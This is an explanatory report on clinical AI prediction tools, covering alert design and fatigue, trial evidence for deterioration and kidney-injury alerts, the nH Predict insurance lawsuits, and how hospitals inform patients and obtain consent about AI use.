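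Net benefit does not measure whether staff have time to review the alerts. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Its example is a 20-bed intensive care unit where software scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores raise an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and with a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of them need no action. A team that will accept only two alerts a day, and wants at least one in three to be useful, needs an alert rate of no more than 1.7% and a positive predictive value of at least 33%. If the model can't meet both limits, the hospital needs a better model or more staff.

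Limiting how many patients a model can flag also limits how many cases it can find, and the share it misses differs between hospitals. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* tested one model on several sets of intensive care patients. When the model flagged the 10% of patients at highest risk, it identified 52% of those who died in one set and 34% in another. To identify 90% of those who died, it had to flag 37% of patients in the first set and 75% in the second.

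Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully, or not at all, after too many unhelpful alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty found mostly negative effects and 14 found mostly positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and others switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Busy wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses, so the alerts may not be the whole cause.

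The timing and relevance of alerts matter as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Some felt little fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them. Low fatigue in a staff survey may therefore mean that staff are ignoring the alerts.

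Software that recalculates a score every few minutes can send the same warning repeatedly. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that updates its predictions every 20 minutes but silences further pages about a patient for six hours after the first. This reduces interruptions, but a patient who gets worse two hours after the first page won't trigger another. Someone therefore has to see the patient well before the six hours are up and decide when to check again.

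### An action, a person and a deadline

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes five ways to present a prediction: a pop-up, a display that staff can consult, a list of high-risk patients, a link to a set of orders, and a message to a particular team. A daily list suits a risk that develops over days, such as a fall or a pressure injury. A message suits a risk that could kill within hours, if the recipient is free to respond.

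Without an agreed response, clinicians do not act on many alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a study in which responding to alerts was optional. Clinicians reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in only 48.4% of the 2,906 hospital admissions that triggered an alert. Cardiac arrests were less common in that group (1.06% against 2.07%), but the researchers had grouped admissions by whether clinicians responded, so the patients who received attention may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis could not fully correct.

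RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sorted patients into three bands using Epic's deterioration score: 0 to 30, 31 to 59, and 60 or above. It sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the doctor in charge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. That team's job is to assess patients who may be deteriorating, so it already knows how to respond to an alert.

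A rehabilitation service could write its own plan in the same form. These examples are based on clinical reasoning, and each service would need to adjust them.

| Complication | Act at | First action | Who | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a stroke | 5% | Check swallowing and listen to the chest | The patient's nurse | Before the next meal | Nurse in charge |
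| Infection after surgery | 10% | Examine the wound | Ward doctor | Four hours | Senior surgeon on call |
| Fall on the ward | 10% | Watch the patient stand and walk; review sedatives | Physiotherapist and ward doctor | Same day | Ward manager |
| Readmission after a knee replacement | 10% | Phone about pain, the wound and exercises | Rehabilitation coordinator | Two days after discharge | Lead physiotherapist |

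The plan also needs exceptions. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case in which a sepsis alert reportedly prompted intravenous fluids for a patient on dialysis, and a clinician intervened in time. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, but someone whose kidneys have failed may be unable to get rid of them. It is safer for a clinician to examine the patient and order tests first, and then decide on treatment.

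### The Danish colorectal programme

At Zealand University Hospital in Denmark, Rosen and colleagues (2025) linked packages of care to a risk score for patients having bowel cancer surgery. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* reports that they built the model from registry data on 18,403 patients, tested it on another 806 and then used it to plan care for 194. The model predicts the risk of death within a year and sorts patients into four groups. Those at higher risk receive more intensive preparation and follow-up. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) gives physical training, nutrition and home visits as examples of this care.

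Medical complications affected 23.7% of the patients in the programme and 37.3% of those who received standard care. Severe complications affected 19.1% and 28.0%, respectively. If the programme caused the whole difference, about one patient in seven avoided a medical complication. Readmissions fell by 35%, and the University of Copenhagen estimates that the programme could free about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

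Patients in the programme had their operations later than those in the comparison group, so other improvements in surgery or nursing could explain part of the difference. The extra care could explain the rest, even if the model contributed nothing. If training and better nutrition prevent a third of complications in anyone who receives them, a surgeon who picked the same patients from experience would get the same result. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* likewise concludes that this design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the accompanying care.

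The choice of outcome is also questionable, because a patient with advanced cancer and a high risk of dying within a year would receive the most intensive package even if their risk of complications after the operation was ordinary. The results are still a good reason to offer high-risk patients more preparation, whether a model or a clinician identifies them.

### What AIDPRO-CRC will test

A randomised trial called AIDPRO-CRC removes most of this uncertainty by giving both groups access to the same four packages. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* sets out the plan for 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. An experienced surgeon assesses the risk unaided for half of them, and the AI model supports the assessment for the other half. If the AI group does better, it should be because patients were better matched to the packages. According to Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations,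 the first patient joined in October 2025, and the researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in February 2027 and end follow-up a year later.

The main outcome for patients' care is its cost, and complications are a secondary outcome. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient, assuming that surgeons tend to put too many patients in the high-risk groups. The cost measure covers the packages that patients are assigned, so a model could lower the measured cost simply by assigning cheaper packages. The complication rates will show only roughly whether that was safe. If 20% of patients in each group of 600 had complications, the 95% confidence interval would allow the true rate to be up to 4.5 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the other group.

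A patient the model wrongly rates as low-risk has surgery sooner but misses the extra preparation, while one it wrongly rates as high-risk may wait two to four weeks longer for cancer surgery. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva cites evidence that delays of up to seven weeks do not reduce long-term survival in stages I to III, but the trial also accepts patients with stage IV cancer. The registration sometimes describes the AI group as surgeons using the model and sometimes as the model assessing the risk, so readers of the results should check how often surgeons changed the group the model had chosen.

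### TECTONICS

TECTONICS was a much larger trial of remote support for anaesthetists during surgery. Clinicians in the control room where Periop ORACLE also took place reviewed cases, watched for alerts and sent recommendations to the operating room. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 71,927 patients.

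| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

The service made no measurable difference to any of the four. One reason may be that it reached few patients. The control room reviewed about a third of the cases assigned to it and delivered alerts for 6% of the patients. In a sample of contacts, operating-room staff followed only about half of the recommendations.

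If 5% of the 2,044 patients with alerts would otherwise have died, and the alerts prevented one in five of those deaths, they would have saved about 20 lives. The trial could not have detected that difference with roughly 650 deaths in each group. King and colleagues therefore can't rule out a benefit for the few patients whose care changed, but they show that a hospital should not expect a service like this to lower its overall complication rates.

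The Danish programme acted days or weeks before surgery, when there was time to treat anaemia or build up strength. An anaesthetist who receives a warning mid-operation has fewer options and is already watching the patient closely. This may partly explain why the results differ, although the Danish effect could be smaller in a randomised trial.

### Alerts that did no good, and one that may have done harm

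Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a display of patients' changing risk across 10,422 hospital visits on an 85-bed heart ward. Staff received training but didn't have to respond to the display in any particular way, and patients did no better with it. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, and tended to move sicker patients into them. Keim-Malpass and colleagues excluded the patients who were moved from the analysis, which could have hidden a benefit.

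A fixed response to a risk score doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery. When the Hypotension Prediction Index reached 70%, anaesthetists followed a set sequence of checks and treatments. These patients spent less time with low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. The trial was too small to show harm or rule out a benefit. The retrospective study *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring in Patients* found more episodes of high blood pressure when anaesthetists used the index, which suggests that false alarms may cause harm.

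The most worrying result comes from a trial of a pop-up alert for kidney injury. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. The alert detected injury that had already begun, so the trial tested how staff respond to alerts, not how well a model predicts. The alert appeared when a clinician who could write orders opened the record, and it offered tests but no treatment plan. The system generated 226,316 alerts, almost 38 per patient, including silent ones in the comparison group.

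In Wilson and colleagues' trial, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Clinicians who saw alerts ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often across the trial, but the measured changes in care did not seem to explain the deaths. Chance may have played a part, because the researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and the finding is based on 92 deaths. It still deserves attention because the ethics boards had waived consent partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

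Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of such alerts and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to have dialysis, which could have been timely or unnecessary. Their kidney injury was less likely to worsen when the alert came with recommended care (relative risk 0.85). That seems to support attaching an action to every alert, but the studies that measured worsening included four that paired alerts with recommended care and only one, the trial by Wilson and colleagues, that used alerts alone.

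### Alerts that seem to have saved lives

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two reduced deaths.

Results from studies without randomisation look more favourable. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, linked a deterioration alert to a 10.4-point lower risk of a combined outcome. That outcome included calls to the rapid response team, so it partly measured staff actions rather than patients' health. At RWJBarnabas, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system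 cuts patient deaths by 18%*. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credit the combination of staff training, alerts and automatic calls to the response team.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports a death rate of 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, after one health system showed clinicians Epic's sepsis scores. But the period with visible scores ran only from late August to late December 2024, while the earlier period included a full winter. Sepsis also became less common, which suggests the patients may have been different.

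The strongest evidence for alerts comes from CONCERN, a warning system that analyses nurses' records as they write them. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses often check a patient more closely when something seems wrong, before the blood pressure or blood tests change much. CONCERN may have worked because it alerted the rest of the team to that worry while there was still time to act.

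## When a recovery forecast limits paid rehabilitation

A warning system such as CONCERN prompts staff to give a patient more attention. A recovery forecast can lead to less care if an insurer uses it to decide how many days of rehabilitation to pay for. Patients and their families accuse the US insurers UnitedHealth and Humana of doing this with a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has yet decided who is right.

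### How nH Predict works

Both lawsuits concern Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 or over. After a hospital stay, a Medicare Advantage plan may pay for the patient to recover in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy.

The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then predicts the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date.

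Such a projection describes what happened to other people. If similar patients stayed for a median of 17 days, up to half of them stayed longer. Some of those who left on day 17 may have gone because their insurer stopped paying, and their stays would count in the data like any others.

### Gene Lokken

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He could not exercise for a month while the bones healed. In late June his orthopaedic doctor allowed him to start putting weight on the leg in a protective boot. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

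UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the dates of one patient's coverage but denies that the company ignored his medical records. The plaintiffs' account of his case does not give the number of days nH Predict projected, so they still have to prove that the forecast led to the denial.

The wider accusations come partly from the plaintiffs and partly from STAT, a health news outlet that investigated naviHealth in 2023.

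| Claim | Who makes it | UnitedHealth's response |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict determines coverage | The plaintiffs | Denies it; says physicians decide |
| naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the projection | STAT, and the plaintiffs citing STAT | Denies it |
| Staff who departed from the projection risked discipline or dismissal | STAT, and the plaintiffs citing STAT | Denies it |
| The tool has a 90% error rate | The plaintiffs, from the results of appeals | Denies it |

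In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) attributes the 1% target to naviHealth's internal documents, which makes the target better supported than the 90% figure. The company's denials are formal replies in a lawsuit and are no more evidence than the accusations.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Optum describes nH Predict as a guide that helps facilities and families plan care. Both sides could be partly right, because a physician may sign every denial while the forecast determines which cases reach that physician and on which day.

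### What the courts have decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) explains that the dismissed claims would have required the court to apply Medicare's standards, whereas the surviving ones depend on what UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) reports that the judge excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process, which can take years.

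At that stage a judge decides only whether the accusations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling does not mean that UnitedHealth did anything wrong. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown only that the company broke its contracts, not Medicare's rules.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. According to Becker's, they include all analysis and discussion of nH Predict, the records of the company's internal AI review board, and performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 patients.

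The judge refused to order the release of the source code or of all employee disciplinary records. The code would show how the tool calculates 17 days, but it probably matters less to the plaintiffs than it seems, because evaluations and pay records could show whether anyone was free to allow 25 days.

The judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding supports the plaintiffs, but it can't show how much of the increase was due to the tool rather than to naviHealth's staff and policies.

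As of Potter's update on 29 September 2026, the case was still a long way from trial, and the judge had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so and set early December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

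UnitedHealth also gained a new defence in September. The plaintiffs want compensation partly for premiums that they say were too high for what they received (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth now argues that this claim is barred by the "filed rate" doctrine, which prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. If the argument succeeds, it could reduce what the company owes without settling how it used the forecast.

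Humana faces a similar case in Kentucky over the same tool. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes JoAnne Barrows, aged 86, whose doctor told her to put no weight on a broken leg for six weeks. Humana stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two weeks. An insurer could argue that she had little use for daily therapy until she could stand on the leg, and a therapist could answer that she first had to learn to get from bed to chair and toilet on the other one. Someone can settle that disagreement by watching her try to move, but not by consulting a database of earlier stays.

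### The 90% error rate

The plaintiffs believe that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, and they call this the tool's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal about 200 of every 100,000 denials and win about 180. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.18% to 99.98%.

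The 0.2% comes from a report on individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance. Potter gives figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023, when patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At exactly 12% and 80%, patients would have overturned 9.6% of all denials. Whether the 88% they didn't appeal were correct is unknown, so the true share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.6%. These figures cover every insurer and every type of care, so they don't give an error rate for nH Predict either. They do show that insurers wrongly or needlessly refused care on a large scale, since roughly 300,000 denials were reversed in one year.

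Appealed cases are not a random sample, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong. If 90 patients with wrong denials appeal and win, and 10 patients with correct denials appeal and lose, the success rate is 90% although only 30% of the denials were wrong. The success rate can also understate the share of wrong denials, since the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. Knowing the system also helps people challenge a denial. UnitedHealth refused inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Perry, another plaintiff, but eventually agreed to pay after his wife, who is a physician, phoned to dispute the decision.

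The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company chose not to defend the denial, not that anyone found it wrong. Independent reviewers often agreed with the company in the plaintiffs' cases. Glennette Kell won her first appeal and lost the next two, Carol Clemens lost all three of hers, and Perry lost at least four. But people who win quickly have less reason to sue, so these cases don't establish the usual success rate.

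nH Predict projects a number of days, so its error is the difference between that number and the days a patient needs. The 90% figure also doesn't measure this difference. It is based on appeals, which leave out everyone whose stay the insurer paid for in full.

An insurer could estimate what share of its denials are wrong by choosing 400 at random, whether or not the patient appealed, and having independent clinicians review the records without seeing the forecast or the original decision. If they judged 120 of the denials wrong, the estimated share would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 35%.

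### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Federal regulations (42 CFR 422.101(c)) require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical need from the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. This wording took effect in January 2024, after most of the denials that the plaintiffs describe. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, clarified that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end a stay based on that prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient first, and the patient must no longer need that level of care.

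CMS kept this standard when it revised its Medicare Advantage rules in April 2025, but did not adopt the extra AI requirements it had proposed a few months earlier. It revises these rules every year, so a clinician should check the current text before relying on it in an appeal.

### A reviewer who cannot disagree

The regulations also require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a denial made on medical grounds. This review doesn't help the patient if the reviewer or the staff preparing the case will be penalized for disagreeing with the forecast.

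If nH Predict projects a 20-day stay, a 1% margin is less than five hours. Nobody can predict recovery that precisely, so a 1% target for each patient would leave staff with nothing to decide. If the target applied to an average instead, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have a margin of 10 days across 1,000 projected days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would exceed that margin, giving the coordinator a reason to send someone else home early.

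This differs from automation bias, in which the software misleads the reviewer. A coordinator under pressure may already know that a patient isn't ready to leave, so training or a better explanation of the forecast wouldn't help. The pressure would also make the tool look accurate, because staff would be adjusting the length of stays to match its predictions.

An auditor can check whether an insurer's reviewers feel free to depart from the forecast by counting how often they allow more or fewer days than it predicts, then looking at what happened to their evaluations and pay. If reviewers almost never depart from it, either the forecast is remarkably good or they don't feel free to disagree. Auditing randomly chosen cases can show which is true. Reviewers' evaluations should depend on whether their decisions fit the patient's records, not on how close they stay to the forecast. A hospital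 can create the same problem without any insurer if a manager criticises therapists whenever a patient stays longer than predicted.

### The case for forecasting

A forecast can help patients when it is used as Optum describes. If a family hears on day 2 that a relative will probably go home around day 17, they have time to order equipment and arrange leave from work.

Insurers also have good reasons to question long stays. A nursing home that charges by the day earns more when patients stay longer, and a patient who no longer needs to be there still risks catching an infection. Therapists disagree about when someone is ready to leave, so a comparison with thousands of similar patients could identify a facility that keeps people unusually long. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied only about 6% of nearly 50 million approval requests in 2023.

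The insurer also has a financial interest. Medicare pays it a largely fixed amount for each member, so it keeps more money when patients leave earlier. Neither the nursing home nor the insurer is a neutral judge of when a patient should leave. A forecast therefore seems most defensible as a reminder to examine the patient. A 17-day projection could prompt a reassessment on day 14, with the reviewer equally free to extend or end the stay.

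### What a treating therapist can document and contest

Lokken's case shows why the wording of notes matters. His physical therapist recorded "Decreased movement/mobility" and "Paralysis/Weakness". UnitedHealth rejected his appeal in a letter saying that he fed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. Neither the notes nor the letter addressed whether he could safely stand up, walk or get to the toilet, or why he needed a skilled therapist to learn to do so.

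A more useful note might read: "Needs one person's help to stand. Walked 20 metres with a frame, up from 5 last week. Lost balance twice when turning; therapist had to steady him. Four steps at home, not yet attempted." It gives measurements that another clinician can repeat and identifies what the therapist does that an untrained helper could not. Progress strengthens the case for coverage but isn't required, because Medicare can also cover skilled therapy that maintains a patient's abilities or slows their decline.

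The therapist should ask the insurer for the specific reason for the denial and for any forecast it used. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refuses such requests by calling the reports proprietary, which the company denies, so it helps to ask in writing and keep the reply. If the insurer provides the forecast, the therapist can check its inputs for errors, such as counting on help at home from a husband who can't lift the patient.

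The insurer normally has to give written notice at least two days before coverage ends, and the patient usually has until noon on the day before it ends to request a fast independent review. The therapist should reassess the patient as soon as the notice arrives and send the results to the reviewer with the physician's recommendation. The therapist should also keep the measurements up to date, because a successful appeal may extend coverage only briefly. Kell received a second denial the day before the reviewer upheld her first appeal.

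A facility can also follow up patients whose coverage ended against its therapists' advice, most of whom may never appeal. The plaintiffs say Perry fell the day after he went home. One fall proves little, but a facility could compare these patients' falls and hospital readmissions in the 30 days after discharge with those of similar patients who left when their therapists thought they were ready.

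## Telling patients and obtaining consent

A family can question a 17-day recovery forecast only if someone has told them it exists. Hospitals often use a single signature on a long form to cover three separate things: telling a patient that AI is used in their care, obtaining consent to treatment that the AI influences, and obtaining permission to use the patient's data.

Clinicians can inform a patient without asking for a decision, but consent requires the patient to decide freely, understanding the main risks and the alternatives. A patient may agree to train on a robot but refuse to let its maker keep the video, so one signature can't cover both. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for bowel surgeons in Britain and Ireland, recommends recording consent separately for treatment, data use and AI development. It also says that surgeons cannot delegate to an AI their duty to obtain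 consent.

### Is AI use something a patient must agree to?

US law on informed consent covers information that would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes an article by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who cite surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. If AI changes how people see their care, its use is material, and on the strictest view it needs specific consent. This argument is weak in assuming that discomfort with AI would affect a patient's decision, since someone may dislike the idea of an infection score and still want the nurse to look at the wound.

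The opposite view is that AI is one tool among many and that ordinary consent covers it. Clinicians seldom tell patients about automated ECG readers or simple risk calculators, although these affect treatment. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture, and change it if the patient objected. Some patients agree. A man interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he doesn't ask plumbers which tools they use. Another interviewee wanted to know if AI was used, because the physician's opinion would then be partly the AI's.

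The second man has a point. The plumber comparison works only if the clinician is really doing the judging, and in Periop ORACLE clinicians' risk ratings moved much closer to the model's once they could see it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, add that AI differs from a colleague's advice because it usually arrives unrequested, prompts an action and is hard to explain. (Some older alarms also arrive unrequested, so this isn't unique to AI.)

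Proportionate disclosure falls between these views. It gives patients more information and more choice as the risk and the software's independence increase. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, reduces it to two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given how likely an error is to reach the patient and how serious it would be. The second is whether the patient can do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or behaving differently. A hospital can use the answers to decide whether to ask for the patient's consent, inform the patient or do neither.

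Stein and colleagues propose notice or consent at every risk level: a written notice for low-risk systems, a simple yes or no (assent) for intermediate ones, and full informed consent for high-risk ones. The high-risk group includes software that acts alone and software whose advice clinicians tend to accept without checking, since human oversight may then be only nominal.

### The three views applied

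| | Specific consent | Ordinary consent | Proportionate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background infection score | Permission before the model runs | No mention | General notice, and an explanation if the score changes care |
| App that changes exercises overnight | Separate consent to the AI | Agreement to exercise is enough | Consent at the start, covering limits, review and when to stop |
| Robot that applies force | Separate consent to the AI | Consent to the robot, without mentioning the software | Consent that covers the force and how it changes |

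Asking for specific consent to use the infection score would take a lot of staff time and give patients little benefit. At two minutes per patient, a hospital with 1,000 surgical patients would spend 33 hours on it. A patient who refused would lose a warning without gaining any obvious protection. Explaining the score only to the 114 patients flagged by the model in the earlier example would take under four hours, and those conversations would be about something that is about to happen, such as a blood test. The other 886 still need the general notice, because a low score can also affect care by reassuring a nurse. If the hospital used the score to delay surgery or withhold treatment, the patient would face a different decision and should hear about the score before making it.

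Ordinary consent fails most clearly with the app. A woman who agreed to ten repetitions has not obviously agreed to let software change the number overnight. If she had to approve every change, she would soon tap "yes" without reading. But she does need to know that the exercises will change, by how much, and whether a professional reviews the changes first. Pan and colleagues also recommend telling users whether professional review is available. Here the information makes her safer, because she has a reason to report her pain honestly if she knows that tonight's score sets tomorrow's exercise.

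The three views differ little on the robot. A therapist already needs consent to attach a machine to someone's arm, and the only dispute is whether to mention the software. The patient should know that the force can change without the therapist touching anything, which matters more than whether the therapist calls this "AI".

Stein and colleagues would require only assent for a highly reliable system, even where the clinical risk is high, and point out that doctors rely on CT scanners whose workings they can't explain. Requiring only assent seems wrong for a robot. A surgeon with excellent results still asks for consent before operating, because the decision belongs to the patient and because a good average may hide poor results in similar patients.

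Proportionate disclosure fits all three cases best. Its main weakness is that the hospital grades the risk of its own tools and saves time by grading them low. A lead can reduce this temptation by including patients in the grading.

### What patients say they want

Jodyn Platt and colleagues surveyed 2,021 US adults in 2023 (Psychiatric News, 2024). Almost 63% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important, and 4.8% said it was not (Michigan Medicine, *People want to know if AI is used in their health care*).

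The most recent large survey is by Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, who questioned 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Seventy-two per cent called it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about AI use. The wish was stronger for some tasks than others: 81% wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes and 56% if it booked appointments. Only 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% weren't sure. (The rise from 63% to 72% may not be a real change, because the questions were different.)

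University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* uses a November 2025 survey to distinguish wanting to know about AI use from wanting a veto over it. The sample was 3,000 US adults, but each answered only one of three sets of questions, so about 1,000 people probably answered these.

| Use of AI | Ask permission each time | Notify only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
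| Clinical notes and visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing or scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

This complicates proportionate disclosure, because a majority of respondents want to give permission whenever AI helps to choose treatment, and almost as many want to give it when AI is used for billing. But saying yes in a survey is easy, and people who want to be asked about billing software may be expressing a general unease about AI. In Yam and colleagues' survey, 63% wanted more say over AI in their care and 21% were content with the say they had, so the unease is widespread even if the remedy is unclear.

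Smaller studies that questioned patients at greater length found more mixed views. Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at a US hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they strongly supported informing all patients (4.48), were lukewarm about a right to opt out (3.33) and rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38). All but one were white and most had degrees. Of 42 heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 thought it important to be told about every use of AI. In discussion, some cared much less about being told when AI was used for scheduling than when it was used for device monitoring, and one wanted to be told so that they would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

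*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at a San Francisco hospital system that serves many poorer patients. Of 313 respondents, 92% wanted to be notified about the AI and 82% wanted a clinician to oversee it. About 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors. Only 5% of the people invited took part, so the 92% may overstate demand for notification.

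The surveys asked people what they want, so they do not show whether telling patients builds trust or, as some clinicians fear, damages it. Finding out would require comparing patients who had been told with patients who had not. The results are also weak evidence of what people with aphasia want, since they would struggle with an online questionnaire.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that general consent law in the United States probably doesn't oblige a clinician to mention AI in most cases, though she notes that there is little case law. Specific duties come from the states. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted 29 new health AI laws in 20 states in the first half of 2026, out of more than 280 bills.

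**California** regulates AI-written messages more than AI-informed care. California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Since 1 January 2025, these messages have had to include a notice that AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The law covers newly created content and not predictions, as LexBlog explains, so it would apply to an app's unreviewed message about a patient's knee if a clinic sent it, but not to an infection score calculated in the background.

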